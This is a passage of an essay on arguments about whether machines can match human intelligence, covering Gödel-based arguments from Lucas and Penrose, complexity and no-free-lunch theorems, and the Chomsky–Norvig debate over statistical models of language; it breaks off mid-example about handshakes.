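Lucas's argument has a gap at the step where a person "sees" that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to model the person's own mind, this means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent.

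The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove any sentence, including its own G, and Lucas could not find a sentence it is unable to prove. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when someone points them out. He argued that a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything at all, and that a machine that makes mistakes but corrects them still has a sentence G.

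This is a reasonable answer to Putnam, but people can be consistent without knowing it. Lucas said that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all, and that they can support the assumption with informal arguments that no formal system captures. The first point gives people a reason to hope they are consistent but no way to find out. The second assumes that the mind isn't a machine, which is what he set out to prove. Lucas himself mentioned that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction.

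*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) supposes that human reasoning is a sound formal system, meaning one that proves only truths. Chalmers argued that we should then expect people to be able to prove that G is true if the system is consistent, but not to prove that it is consistent. He saw nothing strange in that, because such a system might be as complex as the brain. Someone given a printout of the strengths of a hundred trillion connections between neurons could hardly tell from it whether the reasoning those connections produce ever leads to a contradiction.

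### Penrose's arguments

Roger Penrose, whose theory of quantum effects in the brain grew out of this debate, defended a version of Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second book he concluded that mathematicians are not using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers agreed. This conclusion allows that mathematicians use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they can't recognize as sound.

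In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) granted that these are logical possibilities but found them hard to believe. An algorithm that captured human mathematical ability would have to deal with problems beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our ancestors never had to solve such problems to survive. He thought it far more likely that evolution had favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability isn't computational. But a general ability to learn and reason could be useful in many fields that evolution didn't select people for, such as chess, whether or not that ability is computational.

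Penrose also thought that human error didn't undermine his argument, because mathematicians can correct their mistakes and the argument concerns what people can establish in principle. If mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, he said, all of science would collapse. But Chalmers claimed only that people can't be certain the reasoning is sound, not that it is unsound, and science works without that certainty.

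*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a newer argument, which doesn't require people to examine the system and see that it is sound. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that all the methods of proof open to me are contained in a system F.
2. I trust my methods, so F must be sound. It stays sound if I add the true statement "I am F" to make a larger system, F′.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true, and F′ can't prove it.
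4. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F may be.

Chalmers found this much harder to fault than Lucas's argument, but he thought Penrose had rejected the wrong assumption. Using an idea from Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, he showed that a reasoner who is certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction even if it isn't a machine. The contradiction comes from sentences like "I do not believe this sentence". If I believed it, it would be false and I would be unsound. So if I am sound, I don't believe it, which makes it true. If I am certain that I am sound, I can conclude that it is true. But then I believe it, so it is false.

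Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner's beliefs are limited to statements that a particular computation never stops. He imagined a reasoner that believes such a statement if and only if it is true. No computer could do this, but the reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, because the sentence that caused the problem is about the reasoner's own beliefs and not about a computation.

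This answer shows that a reasoner that isn't a computer could consistently trust itself, so Penrose is entitled to blame the assumption that people are computers, but he doesn't show that we have to blame it. The contradiction also goes away if people are computers and can't be certain that they are sound. Contradictions and errors have often surprised mathematicians, so giving up that certainty seems a much smaller step than giving up the idea that computation can do what brains do.

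Feferman's opinion carries some weight because he shared Penrose's conclusion. He was convinced that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, yet wrote that Penrose's argument "does nothing for me personally" to support that view. He also listed technical mistakes in the book, though he didn't think these alone undermined its case. Penrose accepted the corrections.

### Can arithmetic vouch for itself?

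In *Provability of Consistency*, the logician Sergei Artemov (2026) also disputes the argument. He accepts Gödel's mathematics but denies that it stops a system from establishing its own consistency. The formula that Gödel showed to be unprovable is a single claim about all numbers, that none of them is the code of a proof that 0 = 1. Artemov thinks this formula is too strong, because Peano arithmetic can't rule out "non-standard" numbers that code no real proof. He replaces it with an endless list of statements, that 0 is not the code of such a proof, that 1 is not, and so on.

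He then describes a procedure that takes any proof in Peano arithmetic and shows that it doesn't end in 0 = 1. The procedure measures how complex the formulas in the proof are and constructs a definition of truth that works up to that complexity. It then shows line by line that each formula is true by that definition. Since 0 = 1 isn't true by that definition, it can't be the last line. No single definition of truth in arithmetic would work for all proofs, so the procedure constructs one for each proof. Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always succeeds.

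Artemov concludes that machines don't have the limitation that Lucas and Penrose relied on. That depends on whether his list is what people mean by consistency. Peano arithmetic can prove that every statement on the list has a proof, but it can't conclude that they are all true. Artemov also describes a trick procedure that meets the same formal conditions without giving anyone a reason to believe in consistency, so he requires a genuine informal proof as well. If he is right, a machine can establish more about its own reliability than most people thought. It still can't prove G, though, so a follower of Lucas can still cite G as a limit on machines.

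### Two recent impossibility theorems

Panigrahy and Sharan, whose 2025 theorem concerns AI systems that people assume never err, turn the diagonal argument into a result about trust. Their definitions do most of the work:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

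They prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, they write a program that runs the AI system on the program's own text to find out whether the program will always stop. If the system answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system can't answer yes, because that answer would be wrong, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can follow this short proof, but the system itself can only answer "don't know".

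The problem remains even with a time limit. For any number of steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that won't finish within it. People who trust the system can prove this in a few lines, while the system needs almost the full number of steps to reach any answer. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding a route through a network. The problem also remains if the system may give probabilities that are off by as much as 0.25. There is still a program that stops at least 99 per cent of the time, but the system always abstains on it.

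But you can do the same to a person. Imagine a program that emails Anna, a mathematician who is never wrong, to ask whether it will stop. If she replies yes within a week, it loops forever, and otherwise it stops. Anna can't truthfully reply yes in that time, but any colleague who trusts her can work out that the program will stop. This doesn't make her colleagues better mathematicians than Anna. Another AI system could give the right answer about Anna's program, or about the program that the first AI system can't judge correctly.

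Panigrahy and Sharan write that they don't aim to show that human reasoning is superior. Their theorem shows that no system can be infallible, be trusted as infallible, and solve every problem that people can. It doesn't rule out a system that is occasionally wrong, as people are, and still better than them at mathematics.

In the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), independent researcher Fabio Buono makes a broader claim about any "finite syntactic system", meaning one with a finite stock of symbols, starting expressions and rules for rewriting one expression as another. He argues that if such a system is consistent and expressive enough, there is at least one theorem about its own limits that it can't produce. He applies this to AI systems, legal systems and the scientific method.

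The proof has a serious mistake. Buono states that a computer can always decide whether a system can derive a given statement, because it can list all the derivations. The computer will eventually find the statement if it is on the list, but otherwise the search may never end, and no other method works in every case for systems as expressive as his. Gödel's theorem gives a similar conclusion without this mistake, though the result would then be mostly Gödel's.

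Buono acknowledges that his argument supports few conclusions about how AI compares with people. He admits that a language model may not meet his conditions, because it can contradict itself between prompts and may be unable to express the necessary statement about its own rules. He therefore combines the model with a proof checker such as Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step. He calls the objection that humans are also finite, and so have the same limit, "correct in its essential spirit".

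### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A different kind of theorem concerns how long a computation takes. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accepted that human thought may be a form of computation, but denied that training on data could make a machine think like a person, because the computation would take far too long.

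"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" imagines an engineer working in ideal conditions, with any learning method she likes and as many examples of human behaviour as she can use. Her method has to find a program of limited size that does what a person might do noticeably more often than chance would. The paper proves that a method that could always do this in a reasonable time could also solve an NP-hard problem. Under an assumption that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved, the time needed to solve every case of such a problem grows explosively with its size. The paper concludes that AI systems built in the near future could only be decoys, which look like human thought but don't reproduce it.

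The task looks hopeless because no data set will ever contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings of 20 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ such strings, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy published a rebuttal the same year, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He pointed out that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof covers a method that has to work for any pattern of situations and responses, including patterns contrived to be as hard as possible, but an engineer needs a method to work only for the pattern that people actually produce. To repair the proof, van Rooij and her colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that this pattern is hard to learn. They would also have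 to take into account that every learning method favours some patterns over others, and may happen to favour the right ones.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, though it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is easy. Problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of towns is NP-hard, but delivery companies routinely plan good routes.

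Children learn human behaviour, which is also a problem for any theorem implying that it can't be learned. Van Rooij could answer that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. That is true, but then the obstacle is the lack of a head start, and nothing in the theorem prevents engineers from giving a machine one.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the mathematician David Wolpert published the "no free lunch" theorems, some of them with William Macready. They show that all learning methods perform equally well on cases they haven't seen, when averaged over every possible problem. This seems to rule out general intelligence.

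Suppose a program is given the weather, wet or dry, for four days and has to predict the fifth. There are 32 possible five-day sequences. A program that predicts the fifth day will match the fourth is right in 16 of them, and so is a program that predicts the opposite. If all 32 sequences are equally likely, the first four days contain no information about the fifth, so no forecaster can expect to do better than a coin toss.

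In real weather, though, a wet day makes another wet day more likely. Almost all the worlds in Wolpert's average are pure noise, with no laws of nature, no grammar and no lasting objects. A learner that expects simple regularities would do no better than chance when averaged over all these worlds, but it can do very well in ours. The theorems mean that a learner has to make some assumptions about the world, but they don't favour human assumptions over a machine's.

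Two leading AI researchers argued about this in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people seem general only because they don't notice the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he held that brains and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people evolved to hunt and gather, yet they invented chess and built airliners.

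LeCun answered with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A rule that sorts images into two groups has two choices for each image, so there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 possible rules. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each connection, there are at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains. The first exponent has more than 300,000 digits and the second has 16, so brains can apply only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

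The calculation is sound, but nearly all those rules sort images at random, and nobody would want to learn them. LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". His argument doesn't support the hope that people will stay ahead. If human intelligence is a narrow specialization, machines have plenty of room to do better outside it, and no theorem shows that they can't also do better within it.

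A theorem separates machines from people only if people are exempt from it. LeCun and Hassabis assumed that brains are not exempt. Lucas and Penrose argued that people are, but their argument requires people to be certain that their own reasoning is sound, and neither showed that such certainty is possible.

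## What did Chomsky mean by comparing AI to behaviourism?

Noam Chomsky's objection to AI is about what counts as success in science and doesn't rely on a theorem. He thinks that people who fit statistical models to huge amounts of data may become good at predicting what speakers will say, but won't find out how language works.

Behaviourism is the school of psychology that explains behaviour by stimulus, response and reward, without reference to inner structure. Many readers learned of the comparison with AI from an interview in The Atlantic, *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Chomsky and Katz, 2012). The interviewer, Yarden Katz, wrote in his introduction that Chomsky had criticized AI for an approach "reminiscent of behaviorism". Chomsky himself doesn't use the word in the interview, or in the answer about statistics that he gave at the Massachusetts Institute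 of Technology (MIT) in 2011.

Chomsky had drawn the connection himself a few weeks before the MIT event, in his Carleton University lecture *Language and the Cognitive Science Revolution(s)* (Chomsky, 2011). He said that fifty years earlier, the most prominent philosophers and psychologists had thought language was just a matter of conditioning and some obscure notion of analogy. He saw a similar view in 2011, except that its supporters now expected to get everything relevant about a language by running complicated statistics on a mass of text.

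### Skinner's theory of language

The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner studied animals in a box with a bar on one wall. When a rat pressed the bar, a food pellet dropped into a tray, and the rat started pressing more often. Skinner called the food a reinforcer. If pellets came only while a light was flashing, the rat learned to press only then. Skinner could quickly teach rats and pigeons surprisingly complex routines by rewarding small steps towards the behaviour he wanted.

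In *Verbal Behavior* (1957) Skinner applied the same ideas to people. A child makes a sound, adults respond with milk or approval, and the child makes the sound again. Approval works as a "secondary reinforcer" because it has often come with things like food. Someone says "pass the salt" because listeners have rewarded those words with salt. He thought that a psychologist who knew a speaker's surroundings and history of reinforcement could predict what the speaker would say, and that the mind's own contribution was simple.

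Chomsky attacked the book in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). (Katz dates the review to 1967, when an anthology reprinted it with a new preface.) He accepted studying what goes into a speaker and what comes out, since psychologists had little other evidence, but he thought Skinner oversimplified the connection between them.

Chomsky's main argument was that Skinner's terms lose their clear meaning outside the Skinner box. Skinner held that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. But the same person might have said that it was hanging too low, or that it clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner would have to reply that some other property controlled those remarks. Nobody can tell which property controlled the remark until the person speaks, so the theory can't predict what the person will say.

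Chomsky found the same problem with Skinner's other terms. Skinner said that a name is a response controlled by the person or thing it names, but Chomsky had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without either being present. Skinner also said that people obey threats because similar threats were followed by injury in the past. Chomsky wrote that, by this reasoning, nobody would respond properly to "your money or your life" unless they had been killed before.

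Chomsky's harshest criticism was of Skinner's concept of reinforcement. Skinner defined a reinforcer as anything that strengthens a response, so it is true by definition that reinforcement strengthens responses. This does little harm in the laboratory, where an experimenter can still find out which things are reinforcers. But in his book, Skinner says that a writer can be reinforced by readers who live centuries later, and a child alone in a nursery by its own babbling. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way of saying that X wants or likes Y.

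He also had evidence that animals learn without any obvious reward. Once food was put in a maze, rats that had already explored it without food made far fewer errors than rats that were new to it. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was looking out of a window for 30 seconds. Young children of immigrants pick up a new language in the street, including every detail of the accent, while their parents struggle despite trying much harder. Newspaper readers understand sentences unlike any they have met before.

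Chomsky tentatively suggested that the brain may have evolved to work out the rules of Chinese grammar from Chinese sentences and the rules of English grammar from English ones. He admitted in 1959 that no evidence or argument yet showed how much of language learning was due to the surroundings and how much to the child. His suggestion grew into his theory of universal grammar, the inborn human capacity that determines which languages a child can acquire.

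### Learning from reward

Behaviourists lost the argument about language, but AI researchers adopted much of their theory of learning. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by, for example, pulling a loop of string. The cats scratched about until they happened to pull it, and on later trials they got out sooner. Thorndike's law of effect holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a given situation if something satisfying follows it. Developers follow much the same principle when they train language models by reinforcement learning.

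In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula for how fast animals learn what to expect. In a simple form, it is

change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what the animal expected).

The animal therefore learns only when something surprises it. This explains the result of an experiment by Leon Kamin, in which rats first learned that a noise meant an electric shock. Kamin then switched on a light together with the noise and gave the shock as before. The rats learned almost nothing about the light, because the noise had already led them to expect the shock.

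Training a language model uses a similar difference. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.3, the correction to that word's score is proportional to 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. For a wrong word with a probability of 0.2, it is proportional to 0 − 0.2, or −0.2.

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats each trial as a whole, so it can't show how an animal learns from one moment to the next. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method that can, called temporal-difference learning. Its basic step is

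V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the future reward the learner expects in situation s. The next situation is s′, and r is any reward received on the way there. The learning rate, α, sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then food arrives. The learner expects 0.2 units of reward when it sees the light and 0.8 when it hears the tone, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. No food arrives between the light and the tone, so r = 0. The term in brackets is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, and the new value of the light is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.252. The light gains value before any food arrives because it led to a tone that already had value, as in Skinner's secondary reinforcement.

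A program can learn a game in the same way, by treating a move that leads to a promising position as a small success before anyone has won. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the method to train a backgammon program, which played against itself until it was nearly as good as the best human players. Brains may do something similar. In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that certain dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as they would if they signalled the error in brackets.

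Most of Chomsky's objections to Skinner don't apply to these programs. A programmer decides what earns a reward before training starts, so it isn't true by definition that rewarding a behaviour makes it more common, and sometimes the training fails. AI researchers also don't think that what is inside the learner is trivial. The learning rule is simple, but it adjusts billions of settings in a network, which can become extremely complex as a result.

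### Judging by behaviour

AI researchers also resemble behaviourists when they judge a machine by what it does. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its usual form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer pretending to be human, and must tell which is which. The computer passes if it misleads judges often enough. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects in *The Annotation Game* (2008) that this changes the subject, because anyone can observe what a machine does, while thinking is an internal state.

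In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test without any intelligence. A conversation of limited length can go in only a finite number of ways, so Block imagined programmers writing down a sensible reply to everything a judge might type at every point. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers, not just on what the answers are.

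Nobody could build this machine. If a judge can choose from a million messages at each turn, the table needs 10³⁰ entries for the fifth reply alone. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle, but the size of the table is a reason to doubt that a language model is a machine of this kind. A model with a trillion (10¹²) settings can't store that many replies, so it must work most of them out.

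Block's machine by definition holds a conversation as well as a person, so, like Searle's Chinese room, it is no argument against machines that outperform people. It could even do better than a person, because its programmers might spend a year on each reply, which it would then give in a second.

### Chomsky's answer to Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker chaired the opening panel of a symposium on intelligence that MIT held in May 2011 as part of its 150th anniversary. He introduced Chomsky as largely responsible for the overthrow of behaviourism, according to the transcript in MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines* (2011). Near the end, Pinker said that researchers in AI and cognitive science were making more and more use of probabilities learned from enormous amounts of experience, which had played little part in the classic theories, including Chomsky's. He asked Chomsky where he thought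 this trend was going.

In *Keynote Panel*, a transcript on the linguistics blog Language Log, Chomsky said that statistical work on language had produced some successes and a lot of failures, and that all the successes he knew of combined statistics with facts about how language is built.

Chomsky gave the example of how children find words in speech. Speakers don't pause between words, so a child hears a continuous stream of sound. In 1955 he had suggested a way to divide it into words using the probability of each sound given the sounds before it. Inside a word, the next sound is fairly easy to predict. After "eleph", an English speaker expects "ant", but almost anything could follow "elephant". A sudden drop in predictability should therefore mark the end of a word.

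Chomsky had assumed that this would work. He told the audience that Charles Yang, a former MIT student, had shown that it doesn't, because in a language like English the method finds syllables instead of words. It works much better if the learner also assumes that each word has one main stress. There must then be a word boundary between any two syllables with a main stress, and the learner needs the statistics only to find where it is. Chomsky added that newer research got even better results by taking the stress and pitch of whole phrases into account.

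Chomsky wasn't against statistics as such. In the Carleton lecture he had said its role in how children learn language should be a significant area of research, though he thought there were few real results so far. At MIT he criticized people who do sophisticated statistics without any concern for the structure of language. He said they succeed only if success means "approximating unanalyzed data", a definition he believed was new in the history of science.

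Chomsky illustrated his objection by imagining bees studied this way. Scientists who want to know how bees communicate run complex experiments, such as having bees fly to an island to see whether they leave a trail of scent. Someone could instead film many swarms and analyse the films statistically. That person would predict the next swarm better than the scientists could, he said, but the scientists wouldn't care, because they aren't trying to predict swarms. Likewise, someone with films of the leaves blowing past his office window could predict what happens there better than anyone in the physics department. Physicists want to find the laws of motion, so they study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist.

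The linguist Mark Liberman, who had taken courses from Chomsky, checked the claim about bees in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on how bees communicate, distrusted elaborate apparatus. He took up the subject because he had watched bees among flowers and doubted a well-known scientist's conclusion from laboratory tests that they are colour-blind. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent each day of its 25-day life. Liberman thought the trouble with bee science in those years was too little data.

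Liberman is right about how bee scientists work. But he agrees with Chomsky that science mainly aims to explain things, and von Frisch and Lindauer collected their observations for that purpose. Their example shows that scientists can learn a lot from large collections of observations, provided they have a question to answer.

In 1959 Chomsky argued that Skinner couldn't predict what people say. In 2011 he accepted that statistical models could predict well, but complained that they explained nothing. Both times he believed that researchers should study the system inside the speaker, and that no record of behaviour could substitute for doing so.

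The blog Conscious Entities (2012) objected that the comparison with behaviourism is unfair, because behaviourism was a theory of the human mind, while Google Translate was only meant to be useful. That is a good defence of Google Translate, but Chomsky was mainly criticizing computational cognitive science, whose researchers do want to explain the mind. Peter Norvig, in his reply to Chomsky, went further and defended statistical models as good science.

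### Eagles that fly swim

When Katz interviewed him the following year, Chomsky said more about the kind of explanation he wanted. They discussed the neuroscientist David Marr, a colleague of Chomsky's at MIT, who had proposed that scientists describe a system like the brain at three levels.

| Level | What it describes | Example: adding 7 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The task, in terms of input and output | Two numbers go in and their sum comes out |
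| Algorithmic | The procedure | Add 3 to the 7 to make 10, then add the other 3 |
| Implementation | The physical parts that carry it out | Neurons, or the transistors in a calculator |

Chomsky liked the idea of starting with the task. He said biologists know how the roughly 300 neurons of a small roundworm, *C. elegans*, are connected but still can't predict what the worm will do, and perhaps they are looking in the wrong place. But he thought the middle level didn't suit language. He compared knowing a language to knowing arithmetic, which he said isn't a procedure, although people follow procedures when they use it. He illustrated this with the sum in the table and, according to the transcript, got 14. By his own distinction, this mistake in using arithmetic doesn't show a gap in his knowledge of it.

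For language, he gave Katz the sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim". It is grammatical but silly, because "instinctively" has to go with "swim". Brackets show why:

Instinctively, [eagles [that fly]] swim.

The words "that fly" only specify which eagles the speaker means, so "fly" is part of the subject and "swim" is the main verb. Listeners connect "instinctively" with "swim" even though "fly" is closer and would make more sense. Picking the nearest verb would be much easier for the brain, but Chomsky said that no language works that way. He suggested that the mental system behind grammar may not deal with word order at all, and that words get their order only when people put their thoughts into speech or signs.

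He also described experiments with invented languages whose rules do depend on word order, such as making a sentence negative by changing its third word. People can work out such a rule, but they seem to treat it as a puzzle, because the usual language areas of the brain don't become active. When Katz asked whether he found this convincing, Chomsky said it was evidence but "you'd want more".

The eagle example shows that a program can't understand English just by counting which words appear near each other. It would connect "instinctively" with "fly", and more text would probably make the error worse, since people write far more about eagles flying than about eagles swimming. A good model of English has to keep track of structure, but the example doesn't rule out a statistical model learning to do so from text. By 2023, in *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie), Chomsky's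 main complaint was that language models do just as well with impossible languages as with real ones.

### Does the objection limit what machines can do?

Prediction differs from explanation, but that difference alone doesn't limit what machines can do. In Chomsky's own examples, the statistical method predicts better than the scientists do. Babylonian astronomers could predict lunar eclipses from cycles in their records without knowing what caused them.

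In the interview with Katz, Chomsky made the same point about weather. Statistics might give a pretty good idea of tomorrow's weather, he said, but meteorologists want to understand how it works. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on nearly 40 years of weather records. It beat the leading European forecast, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics, on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested. GraphCast contains no equations for wind or heat, although meteorologists had used a physical model to fill the gaps in the records it was trained on.

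Some intellectual tasks, such as science, require explanations. Machines that depend on statistical methods would always be worse than people at science if those methods could never lead to an explanation, but nothing Chomsky said at MIT implies that they can't. He argued that a statistical model of bees isn't a theory of bees. A biologist's brain isn't a theory of bees either, and nobody can fully explain how it works, but it can come up with one. A language model might do the same, and we can find out by reading the theories it writes.

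Chomsky came closest to claiming a fundamental limit on AI when he told Katz that he had always been sceptical of the field. He said its founders were far too optimistic because their goals required a real understanding of systems that people barely understood. That ignorance is a serious limit if engineers have to understand intelligence before they can build it, but they may not have to. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Similarly, the developers of language models know how to train a model but can't fully explain what it has learned.

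Chomsky doesn't regard whether machines think as a factual question. In a filmed talk, *Noam Chomsky – Thought*, he said that it "is like asking whether submarines swim", a comparison that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made in 1984. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but that doesn't affect how fast submarines go. In *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (Chomsky and Polychroniou, 2023), he was asked whether programs would surpass human capabilities. He answered "definitely yes" if that meant performance, and pointed out that pocket calculators had done so long ago.

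He doesn't think the human mind is the highest possible kind, either. In a lecture at the Vatican, *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), he argued that our genes limit what we can understand, just as they let us grow arms but not wings. Rats never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, because they lack the concept. There are probably things people can't understand either, and he thought free will and the creative use of language might be among them. He said a "differently structured intelligence" might find our deepest mysteries simple and wonder why we can't solve them.

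The physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, believes there is no limit to what people can come to understand, because they can always look for better explanations. Chomsky replied that a search can go on forever and still miss things, just as the whole numbers go on forever without including one half.

Deutsch's side can reasonably answer that people, unlike rats, can extend their minds with writing, mathematics and computers. Chomsky himself noted that people can't navigate like ants but can sometimes match them by using instruments. But if he is right about human blind spots, a machine with a different structure could do better than people at the problems people find hardest.

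## What did Norvig reply, and who had the better argument?

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, also spoke at the MIT symposium in 2011. He had spent about 14 years trying to make computers handle language with logical rules before switching to probabilistic methods, so he knew both approaches well. He answered Chomsky in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, an essay on his website.

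In a copy of the essay printed in January 2019, Norvig wrote that Chomsky was wrong to "push the needle so far towards theory over facts", but he later cut that remark. In the current version, he attributes five claims to Chomsky and concedes something on each.

| Chomsky's claim, according to Norvig | What Norvig concedes | What he answers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical language models work as engineering, but that is irrelevant to science | Engineering success isn't the only goal or measure of science | It is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right |
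| Modelling the facts of language accurately is only butterfly collecting | Science needs theories as well as facts | Neither can progress alone, and scientists have mostly gathered facts |
| Statistical models give no insight | Nobody can understand a model by reading its billions of settings | People can study where it succeeds, where it fails and how it learns |
| People don't choose words by looking up probabilities | A simple word-by-word model can't cover all of language | Neither can a grammar without probabilities |
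| There is a proof that statistical models can't learn language, so language must be inborn | People have some inborn ability to learn language | The proof doesn't apply to children, and the ability may itself be statistical |

Chomsky's former student Mark Liberman thought this reading of him was mostly accurate, as he wrote in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*.

### Engineering success as evidence

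Chomsky had complained that statistical work on language had produced a lot of failures. Norvig replied with a survey of the products of the day. Every major search engine and speech recognizer used statistical models. A statistical system was by far the best machine translator for all but one of about 4,000 language pairs. For the remaining pair, Japanese and English, it roughly tied with a hybrid that also used hand-written rules. Norvig added that the ideas of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, brought in several trillion dollars a year, while Chomsky's brought in well under a billion.

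Norvig was right about which methods worked better, and language models have since made the gap much wider. The money the products made is irrelevant, because Chomsky hadn't denied that they were useful. In *butterfly collecting*, a blogger at Conscious Entities took Chomsky to mean that we learn nothing from Google Translate about how people use language, and was surprised that anyone would disagree.

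Norvig's better argument is that a model that works well has probably got something right about language. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre, yet it predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for over a thousand years. He was right about how often the planets return to the same part of the sky but wrong about what they orbit. Similarly, a good language model must have picked up real regularities of English, but people may produce them in some other way.

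### Butterflies, moths and planets

Chomsky claimed that no earlier science had counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. To test this, Norvig read the titles and abstracts in one issue each of the journals *Science* and *Cell*, and looked at the 2010 Nobel science prizes. He judged that every article and prize was more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight, though he warned that he might be biased.

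He probably was. Norvig lists a paper that explains the dark colour of British peppered moths by tracing it to a single recent mutation. Another of his titles begins "Diet Drives Convergence", which is also a claim about a cause. The researchers collected data to answer a question, and Chomsky did not object to that.

Astronomy gives Norvig better examples. Liberman mentioned a 1981 survey of 2,400 galaxies, which gave an early hint that galaxies lie along huge filaments separated by empty space. A reader of Language Log brought up Johannes Kepler, who found his laws of planetary motion in Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions. Newton explained those laws decades later, though he didn't say what causes gravity. So Norvig is right that facts can come before explanations. But Kepler reduced Brahe's records to three short laws, and a model with billions of settings looks more like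 the records than the laws.

### When does a model give insight?

Norvig counts even Newton's law of gravity as a statistical model, because physicists get the strength of gravity from measurements. He assumes Chomsky doesn't object to a model with one or two measured numbers, but Shannon's models of language have far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a model that predicts each word from the previous two needs 100,000³ probabilities, or a quadrillion.

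Norvig's first example of what such numbers can do is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". He calculated how often each pair of letters occurs in a trillion words of English text:

| | IE | EI |
|---|---|---|
| After C | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| Not after C | 0.0163 | 0.0041 |
| Total | 0.0177 | 0.0046 |

(His own table has 0.163 instead of 0.0163, but this is a misprint, and his calculations use the right number.)

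A speller who always writes IE is right in 0.0177 ÷ (0.0177 + 0.0046) of cases, which Norvig gives as 79.3 per cent. Adding "except after C" lowers the accuracy to (0.0163 + 0.0005) ÷ 0.0223, or 75.3 per cent, because words like "science", "society", "ancient" and "species" outnumber words like "receive".

The data showed that a spelling rule taught for generations needed correcting. But many British children learn a longer version, which applies only when the letters make an "ee" sound. Under that version, "science", "society" and "ancient" are no longer exceptions, though "species" still is. Nobody could find this improvement by counting letters alone, because it depends on sounds. Norvig more or less agrees. He says that a bigger table of letter sequences might be ten times more accurate without giving any concise insight into spelling. That insight would require a model that accounts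 for sounds, syllables and word origins, which he says could also be statistical.

His other example is about handshakes. When the US Supreme Court meets, every justice shakes hands with every other. Each of n justices shakes n − 1 hands, but this counts every handshake twice, so the total is n(n − 1)/2. A table can give the same totals:

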